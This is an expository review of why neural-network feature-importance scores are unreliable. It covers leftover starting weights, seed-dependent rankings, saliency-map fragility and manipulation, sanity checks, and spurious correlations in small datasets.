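*Minnorm training* (2018) tests a more direct method, an algorithm that shrinks the weights while still fitting the training examples. In deep linear networks trained on too few examples, the algorithm removed the effect of the starting weights on test error. These networks eventually did as well as a network with its frozen weights deleted.

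Adversarial training can also correct random weights left over from initialization. The perturbed examples vary in directions that the original examples do not, so the gradient in those directions is no longer zero.

### Data that nearly fill the space

Real data rarely lie exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 of 784 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 of 3,072 do so in CIFAR-10. The images still vary a little along most of the other directions, so training changes the weights there, but slowly. By Advani and Saxe's formula, a direction with one ten-thousandth the variance of another takes 10,000 times as long to learn. Leftover starting weights can therefore survive an ordinary training run, even though longer training would eventually remove them.

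*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which removing unused directions from the data did not make networks robust, as it should have if those directions were the main cause of fragility. The paper argues that some directions with little variance are needed to separate the classes. For example, wing length distinguishes most birds from insects, but a hummingbird's wings can be shorter than a large insect's, so a classifier also needs to know whether the animal has a beak. Gradient descent learns wing length first because it varies more, and can reach perfect accuracy while relying too little on the beak, with a decision boundary that passes very close to some examples.

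Haldar and colleagues prove that logistic regression and two-layer linear networks learn more slowly in the low-variance directions. In their experiments, much longer training made networks more robust, as did optimizers that compensate for differences in variance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that long training made their image networks less robust, so longer training is not a dependable remedy.

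The derivation also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's past gradients. A weight on an input that is always zero still does not change. But if one input is always twice another, gradient descent changes their weights in the ratio 2 to 1, whereas Adam changes them by roughly equal amounts. Adam therefore also moves the weights in the off-data direction, and not necessarily towards zero.

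Batch normalization rescales each neuron's sum to a standard spread across a batch of examples, so dividing all of a neuron's starting weights by 10 initially has no effect. Haldar and colleagues found that batch normalization also reduced the benefit of longer training. Convolutional networks use the same weights at every position in an image, so a pixel that is always black has no weight of its own, although some patterns within a patch may still never occur.

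More recent evidence comes mainly from graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on how far an attack can move such a network's output, and the limit rises with the size of the starting weights. In its basic form, the limit also roughly doubles per layer with every pass through the training data, so it is far too loose to predict actual damage. In the paper's experiments, the choice of starting weights changed robustness under attack by up to 50%. That figure includes every effect of the starting weights, including how they influence training in directions where the data do vary. It is still unknown how much of the fragility of large image or language models comes from leftover weights.

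## Importance that changes when the network is retrained

Two networks trained on the same data can respond differently to the same input, partly because training can leave some of their starting weights unchanged. Even when training adjusts every weight, many different solutions often predict equally well. Retraining with a new seed can therefore produce a different list of important inputs without changing the network's accuracy.

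### Many networks that fit equally well

A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. The Rashomon set is the collection of models whose error is within a small margin of the best possible. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

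Collinear inputs make this set large, even when they are not exactly equal. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature, each with its own random error. The temperature has variance 1 and each error has variance 0.1, so the readings have a correlation of 0.91. A linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ then has a mean squared error of

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + 0.1\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

The lowest possible error is 0.048, with a weight of 0.48 on each reading. The pairs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) both have an error of 0.052, less than 10% higher, so a Rashomon set with a 10% margin contains both. The two pairs rank the thermometers in opposite orders. With enough data, training this linear model would find the single best pair of weights, where the two thermometers tie. But a deep network's loss usually has many minima, so different seeds can lead to different networks however much data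 there is.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a general version of the argument in *The Attribution Impossibility*. It applies when two inputs can be swapped without changing the joint distribution of the inputs and the target. In any network that relies more on the first input than on the second, exchanging the weights attached to the two reverses their ranking but leaves the average error over the whole population unchanged.

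This proves that the second network exists, but training might never find it. Caraker and colleagues argue that training finds the two orders equally often if the method treats both inputs alike. Their argument also requires that exact ties have zero probability, which they establish only informally.

Underspecification affects predictions as well as importance scores. D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compared networks that differed only in their training seed. The networks did about equally well on standard test data but differed on stress tests of conditions that matter in use. For example, networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina performed similarly on ordinary test images but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training.

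The two thermometers would produce the same pattern. If the first one drifts up by 1 degree, the model with weights (0.6, 0.4) is off by a further 0.6 degrees, and the model with weights (0.4, 0.6) is off by a further 0.4 degrees.

### Averaged Jacobians in remote sensing and climate modelling

Remote sensing researchers encountered this problem long before "underspecification" became a common term. Aires, Prigent and Rossow (2004), in *Neural network uncertainty assessment using Bayesian statistics with application to remote sensing*, studied networks that estimate surface temperature and water vapour from satellite measurements. Many of those measurements are collinear, so a network could have small output errors but unreliable slopes. The researchers sampled many plausible sets of weights to measure how much each slope, an entry in the network's Jacobian, varied. They then used principal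 component analysis, which re-expresses correlated quantities as uncorrelated combinations, to suppress the effect of the collinearity.

*Reducing uncertainties in neural network Jacobians and improving accuracy of neural network emulations with NN ensemble approaches* (Krasnopolsky, 2007) reports that averaging the Jacobians of several networks reduced both their random errors and their most extreme values. The networks were emulations, which imitate a slow component of a weather or climate model. An emulation's Jacobian contains the slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Data assimilation, the process of adjusting a model's state to fit new observations, uses these slopes to determine which inputs to adjust and by how much.

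Averaging works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If $F$ is the mean output of $M$ networks $f_1, \dots, f_M$, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_j} + \dots + \frac{\partial f_M}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

Averaging slopes over $M$ networks barely changes the ones that the data determine, because they are nearly the same in every network. Slopes that depend on the seed vary independently around their mean, so averaging shrinks their random part in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. With 25 networks, for example, the random contribution of leftover starting weights falls to a fifth of its size in a single network.

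The benefit of averaging depends on keeping the signs of the slopes. For example, if two inputs are always equal, one model might give them weights (50, −49) and another (−49, 50). Averaging the two gives the sensible model (½, ½). Averaging the absolute slopes instead gives each input a score of 49.5, which correctly describes a typical individual model but greatly overstates the sensitivity of the averaged model.

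### Why no fixed ranking fits every model

Caraker and colleagues call their main result an impossibility theorem. It concerns rankings of inputs by importance, and it uses three definitions:

- a ranking is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever the model's score for the first is higher;
- a ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce;
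- a ranking is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

The theorem states that no ranking can have all three properties if one input scores higher than another in one model but lower in a second model. A complete ranking must place one of these two inputs above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps the same order for both models. That order contradicts the scores in one of the models, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

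The proof is short because the definition of stability is strict. A single fixed ranking cannot match two models whose importance rankings differ, whatever the cause. The theorem therefore matters in practice only to the extent that real networks differ in this way, which has to be tested by experiment.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads are independent researchers, and much of their case for the wider theory rests on machine-checked proofs. They wrote 305 theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The check guarantees that the theorems follow from the paper's 16 axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models. The impossibility theorem depends on none of the axioms, only on the premise that two models disagree.

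Several of the numerical results depend on the axioms. One axiom makes an input's score proportional to how often the model uses that input. But in boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, the ratio of score to use had a standard deviation of 35% to 66% of its mean. Caraker and colleagues therefore treat their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. For neural networks, they give no formula for how unequal the scores of two interchangeable inputs will be.

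### How often networks disagree

The paper's main test on neural networks uses the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which have 569 samples and 30 inputs. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks and estimated Shapley values for each. They called a pair of inputs unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. By this definition, 380 of the 435 pairs (87%) were unstable.

Some of that could be noise in the scores themselves, because the software estimates Shapley values by sampling. To measure the noise, the researchers scored one fixed network 20 times, each time with a different background sample of 50 examples.

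| What varied | Unstable pairs, out of 435 | Average flip rate | Flip rate for largest perimeter and largest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 380 | 28% | 40% |
| The background sample, 50 examples | 47 | 3% | 0% |
| The background sample, 200 examples | 18 | 2% | 0% |

By this count, differences between networks cause about eight times as many unstable pairs as scoring noise. But each new seed also changed which examples went into the training and test sets, so the 380 pairs reflect changes in the data as well as randomness in training. For boosted trees on the same data, keeping the training and test sets fixed cut the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. If the networks' count fell by the same proportion, about 240 pairs would remain, which is still about five times the number from scoring noise.

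The 435 pairs are all the possible pairs of the 30 inputs, including pairs that are far from interchangeable. The swapping argument applies only to interchangeable inputs, so it cannot explain all of this instability.

Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, separates the effect of the seed from that of the scoring method more cleanly. For each of four online courses, she and her co-workers trained five networks that differed only in their seed to predict from students' clicks who would pass. On one course the balanced accuracy, which gives passing and failing students equal weight, was 0.98, with a variation of only 0.01 between networks. The importance scores, which ran from 0 to 1, came from the smallest change in a student's behaviour that would alter the prediction. Total time spent on videos in week 10 scored 0.00 in one network and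 0.34 in another.

The researchers then kept the best network for each course and changed only the seed of the scoring method. The scores varied much less, and for two of the courses they hardly varied. These scores are not Shapley values, so the instability across seeds is not limited to one kind of score.

Users may not expect such disagreement. In interviews, 15 education researchers considered two hypothetical models with the same design and accuracy. Both classified a student as struggling, but for somewhat different reasons. Three of the researchers could not imagine that happening.

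Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, found similar variation in a setting where the ranking itself is the goal, because biologists use it to choose molecules for further study. The networks classified lung cells by influenza infection, using measurements of proteins, lipids and metabolites. The two datasets had 60 and 120 samples, and each covered more than 4,000 molecules.

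Training used all the samples at every step, so the only randomness came from the starting weights and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. Some molecules that ranked near the top in one run fell below the median in another. Others usually ranked near the bottom but occasionally came close to the top, so a biologist who trained only one network could mistake them for strong candidates.

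The selected molecules were still useful for prediction. On the larger dataset, Claborne and colleagues took the top 10% of molecules from each network and trained a random forest, another kind of classifier, on those alone. Its average score was 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the networks with all the inputs. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A short list that predicts well is weak evidence that its molecules are the important ones, because a different list may predict equally well. With so few samples, though, part of the variation may come from overfitting rather than overlap between molecules.

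The largest survey in Caraker and colleagues' paper covers 77 public datasets, but it used only boosted trees, so it provides little evidence about how common the problem is in networks. They trained 20 models per dataset and found at least one unstable pair of correlated inputs in 52 datasets, or 68%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for larger ones. Some of that increase comes from the counting method, since one unstable pair is enough to count a dataset and datasets with more inputs have more pairs.

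For the same reason, the description of 68% as a conservative lower bound is doubtful. Testing with only twenty models can miss unstable pairs, but it can also wrongly flag stable ones. A pair that truly flips 5% of the time, half the threshold, still has a 7.5% chance of crossing it. In a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs, some false positives are likely.

### Rankings that stay much the same

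Other studies report more stable results. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise blood cells exposed to interferon-β, an immune protein. They ranked genes with three gradient-based methods and describe the rankings as reproducible across five seeds. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) ranked regions of face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans by their importance to different models. The correlations between those rankings were stable across seeds.

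These findings are compatible with the unstable pairs, partly because the studies measure different things. Michiels and colleagues average each gene's score over many cells, which removes some of the variation in single predictions. Achara and colleagues combine neighbouring pixels into regions and take the median rank over all test images. Neighbouring pixels are usually collinear, so pooling them hides any difference in how two networks divide weight among them.

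A correlation between whole rankings also barely changes when neighboring inputs swap places. Suppose retraining swaps the first and second of 1,000 ranked inputs, the third and fourth, and so on down the list. That reverses 500 pairs, but the rank correlation between the two lists is still above 0.9999.

Caraker and colleagues found a milder case of this in DistilBERT, a small language model. They fine-tuned it with five seeds to judge the sentiment of sentences, and scored each word by the attention it received from the rest of the sentence. The word rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between seeds, but 14.5% of neighbouring pairs were unstable. "Not" and "bad" swapped order 40% of the time. Attention is a rough guide to importance, and the test used only ten sentences.

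Instability also requires two inputs to have similar importance. In boosted trees trained on the breast cancer data, two inputs with a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance scores switched order 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different scores, switched 2% of the time. On a set of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. Age and length of credit history, for example, had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. Correlation alone therefore doesn't reliably predict instability. The simplest way to check whether a ranking is stable is to train a few more networks and compare their rankings.

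### How many models to average

Fixing the seed makes a ranking repeatable, but the choice of seed is arbitrary, and the ranking may change as soon as someone updates the data or the settings. Averaging the scores over many seeds deals with the randomness directly. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between two inputs' average scores, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, from one seed to the next, of the difference between their scores. If the differences are roughly normal, an average over $M$ models puts the two inputs in the wrong order with probability

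$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table gives the result for a gap of 0.02 and a spread of 0.1. The last column is the chance that two analysts, each averaging over their own set of models, get opposite orders.

| Models averaged | Spread of the average difference | Chance of the wrong order | Chance that two analysts disagree |
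|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 42% | 49% |
| 25 | 0.02 | 16% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2% | 4% |

Reducing the chance of a wrong order to 5% takes 68 models. The number needed grows with the square of $\sigma/\Delta$, so half the gap would require four times as many. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models and report that this brings the flip rate below 1% in one of their synthetic tests, but no single number suits every pair because $\sigma/\Delta$ differs between pairs.

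The formula can overestimate the flip rate for close pairs. Caraker and colleagues compared its predictions with the observed flip rates of 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when the gap was at least half the spread. For smaller gaps, like those in the table, it predicted a flip rate of 40% on average, but the observed rate was 18%.

Averaging importance scores over several models makes rankings more stable, whereas scoring one model more carefully does not. In a synthetic test with a correlation of 0.9, a single model's ranking had a flip rate of 18.7%. Resampling to stabilise that model's Shapley values left the rate at 18.8%, but averaging over 25 models reduced it to 3.7%. Another method, which left pairs of inputs unranked if their confidence intervals overlapped, had a similar flip rate of 3.1% but ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

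In the paper's experiment on breast cancer data, the flip rate in boosted trees for the least stable pair fell from 45% with one model to 30% with 25 and zero with 50. The zero probably overstates the benefit of averaging. By the formula, this pair needs about 120 models to reach 5%, but the experiment had only 50 to draw from, so every average of 50 probably used the same models.

If two inputs are equally important, each has a 50% chance of ranking above the other, however many models are averaged. Caraker and colleagues prove that averaging gives an exact tie, but only for a balanced set of models. In a balanced set, each of the interchangeable inputs dominates equally often, which rarely happens exactly with random seeds.

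The analyst has to decide when two inputs are tied. A common rule, which the paper also uses, treats them as tied if their average difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error. In the example from the table, the average difference is one standard error with 25 models and two with 100, so the two inputs would usually count as tied with 25 models and about half the time with 100.

The main drawback is that 25 models take 25 times as much training as one. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five and training more only for pairs that remain unclear. They estimate this would take about 12 models on average for datasets like those they surveyed. Even five runs may be too many for a large network. Swamy tested adversarial training, which needs only one network. It made the importance scores more consistent across seeds in some settings, with about the same accuracy, presumably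 because it restricts how the network can respond to small changes.

Claborne and colleagues recommend looking at how an input's rank varies across runs, because a molecule that always ranks in the middle can have the same average rank as one that alternates between top and bottom.

### Whether a tie is the right answer

If two inputs are interchangeable, neither is more important than the other, so a tie is correct. The impossibility theorem treats a ranking with ties as incomplete, so on this view it rules out only rankings that put interchangeable inputs in order, which nobody should want. Caraker and colleagues largely agree. They argue that a tie reflects the symmetry in the data, and that the order within a tied group is exactly what would change if someone retrained the model.

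A tie in importance between two inputs can describe the data well but misrepresent how a particular network uses them. Suppose a company deploys a network that puts all its weight on the first of two thermometers. Only a fault in that thermometer would affect the output, but an average over retrained networks would give the two equal importance, so the operator would not know which one to check.

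The same conflict arises when people are entitled to an explanation. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with several correlated kinds of income and trained 25 boosted-tree models on them. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. Averaging across the models gave every applicant a stable reason. But a lender decides with one model, and the averaged reason may not be the main reason for refusal in that model.

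Inputs that are interchangeable for prediction can differ in what they cause. When one gene regulates another, their activity may rise and fall together, so a network can use either. A drug that acts on the regulator would affect both genes, but a drug that acts on the regulated gene would not affect the regulator. Giving the two genes equal importance therefore describes the predictions correctly but doesn't help in choosing a drug target. Michiels and colleagues separate such genes by supplying a map of which genes regulate which and using it to reassign importance to the regulators. Retraining on the same measurements could not provide that information, even with many random seeds.

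For many purposes, one score for the whole group of collinear inputs is enough. When two inputs are always equal, for example, every linear model that fits puts the same total weight on the pair. The total has to be a signed sum, since adding absolute values would give 99 instead of 1 for the weights (50, −49).

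## Importance scores that change when the input barely does

Even if a network isn't retrained, a tiny change to an example can leave the network's answer the same but produce a very different list of important inputs. A doctor who uses this list to decide where to take a biopsy could not tell from the answer that the list had changed.

### The hotter of two sensors

Suppose a fire alarm responds to the hotter of two sensors, so that $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. A network with three ReLUs computes this function exactly:

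$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

The last two terms add up to $x_2$, and the first adds $x_1 - x_2$ when $x_1$ is larger. At the point (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), so only the first sensor appears important. At (0.99, 1.00) the gradient is (0, 1), so only the second does. The output is 1.00 at both points, and each reading differs by only 0.01.

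| Score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Shapley values, absent inputs set to 0 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.495 and 0.505 |
| Gradient averaged over random noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 |

Integrated gradients averages each feature's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's distance from its baseline value. It switches here too, because the hotter sensor is hotter along the whole line. The Shapley values change by only 0.01, although their order still reverses.

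The mistake is to assume that the slopes at one point also describe the points around it. The gradient is correct at both points. At (1.00, 0.99), a small enough change in the second reading has no effect. The network also behaves correctly, since the alarm should respond to the hotter sensor.

### Kinks and curvature

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes the general cause of these unstable scores in ReLU networks. The gradient is constant within each linear piece of the network and jumps at the boundaries between pieces, even though the output hardly changes there.

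The gradient of a smooth function changes gradually. A small input change $\delta$ alters it by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use this approximation to argue that having many inputs makes explanations more fragile. For a single neuron with output $g(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)$, where $g$ is a curved function, every slope changes by the proportion

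$$\frac{g''}{g'}\,(w_1\delta_1 + \dots + w_d\delta_d).$$

The sum in brackets is the shift in a linear neuron's output. If each input can change by at most a fixed amount, the largest possible shift grows with the number of inputs. But every slope changes by the same proportion, so the ranking of the inputs stays the same. The ranking can change only if the network has neurons that respond to different combinations of inputs, as the alarm network does.

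### Random and designed changes to photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a pretrained convolutional network. They scored the pixels with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. They compared the scores before and after a change using rank correlation and the share of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels that stayed in the top 1,000.

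As a baseline, they moved every pixel up or down at random by a fixed amount. Within the same limit per pixel, they also designed changes to lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels, move the centre of the importance map or draw importance to a chosen region. The designed changes could not alter the predicted class.

For all three scores, random changes of 8 brightness levels, on a scale of 0 to 255, left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. Changes designed to alter the scores were far more effective and did not significantly alter the network's confidence. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the researchers moved the importance to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest score to manipulate.

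The overlap figure exaggerates how different the maps look after random changes. Ghorbani and colleagues report that these changes affected local patches but left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. If the top-ranked pixels formed a line one pixel wide, moving the line sideways by one pixel would reduce the overlap to zero, but a viewer would hardly notice.

In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the importance scores were harder to change. This fits the argument about dimension, but the two tests also used different networks and kinds of image, so they do not isolate the effect of dimension.

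The researchers also show that, in networks with more than one layer, the direction that changes the importance scores fastest can differ from the one that changes the prediction fastest. A network that withstands adversarial examples may therefore still have fragile explanations.

### Copying the explanation of another image

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the importance map of one image match a map they had chosen in advance. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like that of a cat. They adjusted the image $x'$ by gradient descent to reduce

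$$\|h(x') - h_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the importance map, $g$ is the network's output, $x$ is the original image and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for changing the output.

They tested six kinds of score on the VGG-16 network, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, and the network's predicted class never changed. The median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

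They attribute this to the shape of the surface formed by inputs that give the same output. Moving along this surface keeps the output constant, but the gradient, which is perpendicular to the surface, turns quickly wherever the surface bends sharply. In the alarm example, the points with an output of 1 form a right-angled corner at (1, 1), where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

A kink has infinite curvature, so Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus:

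$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z}).$$

A smaller $\beta$ makes the curve gentler. The gradient's direction provably changes by at most $\beta C$ times the distance moved along the surface, where $C$ depends on the weights and on how small the gradient can get.

In the alarm network, the greatest curvature is about $0.7\beta$, and the two points are about 0.014 apart. With $\beta = 1$, a gradient scaled to length 1 therefore changes by at most 0.01 between them, compared with 1.41 for the ReLU version.

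### Smoothing and what it hides

This result suggests fixing the problem by computing the importance scores with softplus and a $\beta$ of about 1, while keeping the original network for predictions. An older method, from *SmoothGrad* (2017), averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods agree for a single neuron if the noise has a suitable distribution. Both methods recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and both made maps substantially harder to manipulate when the attack targeted the smoothed score directly. Softplus needs one gradient calculation, whereas averaging typically needs 10 to 50.

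The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that averaging makes maps clearer but less precise about the input itself. In the alarm example, the averaged gradient gives the cooler sensor a score of 0.47, even though a tiny change in its reading has no effect. The user also cannot tell from this score that the input is near a kink.

Smoothing can make an important input look unimportant. The function $f = |x|$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 0.01$ and −1 at $x = -0.01$. Averaging the slope over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a score of 0.08 at $x = 0.01$, because the positive and negative slopes nearly cancel.

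The smoothed score may also describe a different function. With softplus and $\beta = 1$, the alarm network's output at (1.00, 0.99) would be 1.69 instead of 1.00. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out a related problem with averaging. The added noise pushes some inputs outside their valid range, and the slopes there add noise to the map.

### Training networks with less curvature

Developers can also reduce the curvature of the network itself. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) tried weight decay, training with softplus in place of ReLU, and penalizing the size of the Hessian. Computing the full Hessian takes one backward pass through the network per pixel, so they estimated its size from a few random directions.

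They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixel range lowered accuracy only mildly but made the importance maps much less similar to the originals. All three methods made the maps more stable, and combining them worked best.

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) instead trains networks specifically to keep the ranking of inputs stable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) says that explicit curvature penalties and adversarial training require too much computation and memory for large models, and proposes reducing curvature indirectly.

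### Maps that hardly change when the weights do

A score that ignores the network can be perfectly stable, so stability alone does not make a score good. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether scores depend on what a trained network has learned by replacing its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. A score that does depend on it should change substantially.

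The gradient maps changed when the researchers randomized the network's layers, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, showed no change even after they had randomized every layer. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

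The signs of the scores from integrated gradients and from the product of gradient and input changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps. Multiplying by the input helps to explain why the outline remained. If the black background around a digit has the value zero, the background pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape is visible even when the network is random.

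In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training examples. These networks had learned nothing about the true link between images and labels, and their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. But Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the predicted class, so its map could be mistaken for a sensible explanation.

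Later work questioned how general these verdicts are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to identify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object and passed the checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how the tester randomizes the weights.

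Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, uses it to check the maps of a new image model. But passing the test is weak evidence that a score is accurate, because a formula that scrambled the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass.

### Telling three faults apart

An explanation can change because the network's slopes change or because the scoring method is unreliable, but an explanation that never changes may not depend on the network.

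| Fault | Example | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable network | Slopes that jump between two similar photographs | Nudge the inputs of each photograph and compare the changes in output | Train for lower curvature |
| Unstable score | Scores that change when the network's behaviour does not | Score the same behaviour again, with new random samples or in different units | Take more samples or use another score |
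| Score that ignores the network | Guided Backpropagation in the weight test | Randomize the weights | Use another score |

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute their results to unstable networks, because the gradient correctly measures the slopes before and after the input changes. Random sampling can also make scores unstable. When Caraker and colleagues rescored one fixed network with new background samples, some pairs of inputs changed order.

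A change of units can have the same effect. If a network's output equals a temperature in degrees Celsius, its importance score, the gradient times the input, is 1 at 1 °C. If a developer switches the input to kelvin and subtracts 273.15 inside the network, the output and the slope stay the same, but the score becomes about 274.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that common stability tests treat weaknesses of the network as flaws in the importance score. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised the share to 85%. Because an explanation should change when the network's answer does, they compare importance maps only between inputs that are close together, belong to the same predicted class and receive similar scores from the network for that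 class.

This removes one source of confusion but does not fully separate the effect of the network from that of the score. The alarm network gives exactly the same output at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), so the test would treat the two points as similar. It would then rate the gradient as unstable, even though the gradient correctly reflects a change in the network's slopes.

Another common measure is max-sensitivity. In the version that *FRInGe* (2026) uses, the tester scales each map to length 1, tries ten small random changes to the input, and records the largest change in the map relative to the size of the input change. The gradient's ratio is 100 for the two points in the alarm example. Ten random changes can easily miss the worst case when there are thousands of inputs.

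*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 scoring methods on eight image models, including a convolutional network and several vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. Methods that ranked well on the convolutional network did not reliably do so on the transformers. Grad-CAM and a variant of it were much less stable on transformers in which each patch can use information from every other patch.

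Attention Rollout, which traces how a transformer combines its patches, gave stable maps but located the object in the image poorly. It was tested on only one model because it could not run on the other seven.

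## Importance given to noise when training examples are few

A small training set can lead a network to rely on irrelevant inputs. When there are many inputs and few examples, some inputs correlate with the target by chance, and the training loss does not distinguish these correlations from real relationships.

### How noise comes to look relevant

Suppose the inputs are pure noise, independent of the target and of one another. In a sample of $n$ examples, the correlation between one such input and the target varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance of a value more than $z$ standard deviations from zero falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$. Among $d$ inputs, the largest value therefore lies near the point where this chance equals $1/d$, which makes the strongest sample correlation about

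$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{n}}.$$

For 10,000 inputs and 100 examples, the formula gives 0.43, slightly above the typical value of about 0.39. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives 0.043.

With 100 examples, a relevant input whose sample correlation is 0.3 would rank behind about 25 of the 10,000 noise inputs, but with 10,000 examples it would rank ahead of all of them.

The strongest chance correlation depends much less on the number of inputs than on the number of examples. Keeping it below 0.1 takes about 1,800 examples for 10,000 inputs and about 2,800 for a million. An algorithm that tested inputs one at a time and kept only the most strongly correlated could therefore handle a very large number of irrelevant inputs, but ordinary network training doesn't select inputs this way.

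### Why a network uses the noise

Suppose a linear neuron has 10,001 inputs, each +1 or −1. The first input always equals the target, and the other 10,000 are noise. If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its input and the target over the $n$ training examples. If the step size gives the first input a weight of 1, the noise inputs get weights with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

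Each noise weight is small, but there are 10,000 of them. On a new example, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is now the number of noise inputs.

| Training examples | Largest noise weight | Spread of the combined noise | Errors on new examples | Worst-case shift, each noise input moved by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 10 | 46% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 1 | 16% | 0.80 |
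| 1,000,000 | 0.0043 | 0.1 | almost none | 0.08 |

When trained on 100 examples, the neuron does little better than guessing, even though one of its inputs is the answer. It is also fragile, because tiny changes to the noise inputs can affect its output eight times as much as the correct input does.

The noise looks useful during training because every training label partly determines each noise weight. On a training example, the parts determined by that example's own label all move the output toward the correct answer. With 100 examples, these parts together contribute about 100, compared with 1 from the first input. Further training doesn't correct this, because the weights stop changing once the neuron fits all 100 labels exactly, and at that point the first input supplies only about 1% of its output on the training examples. A deep network has more ways to fit the labels because it can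 also use combinations of inputs.

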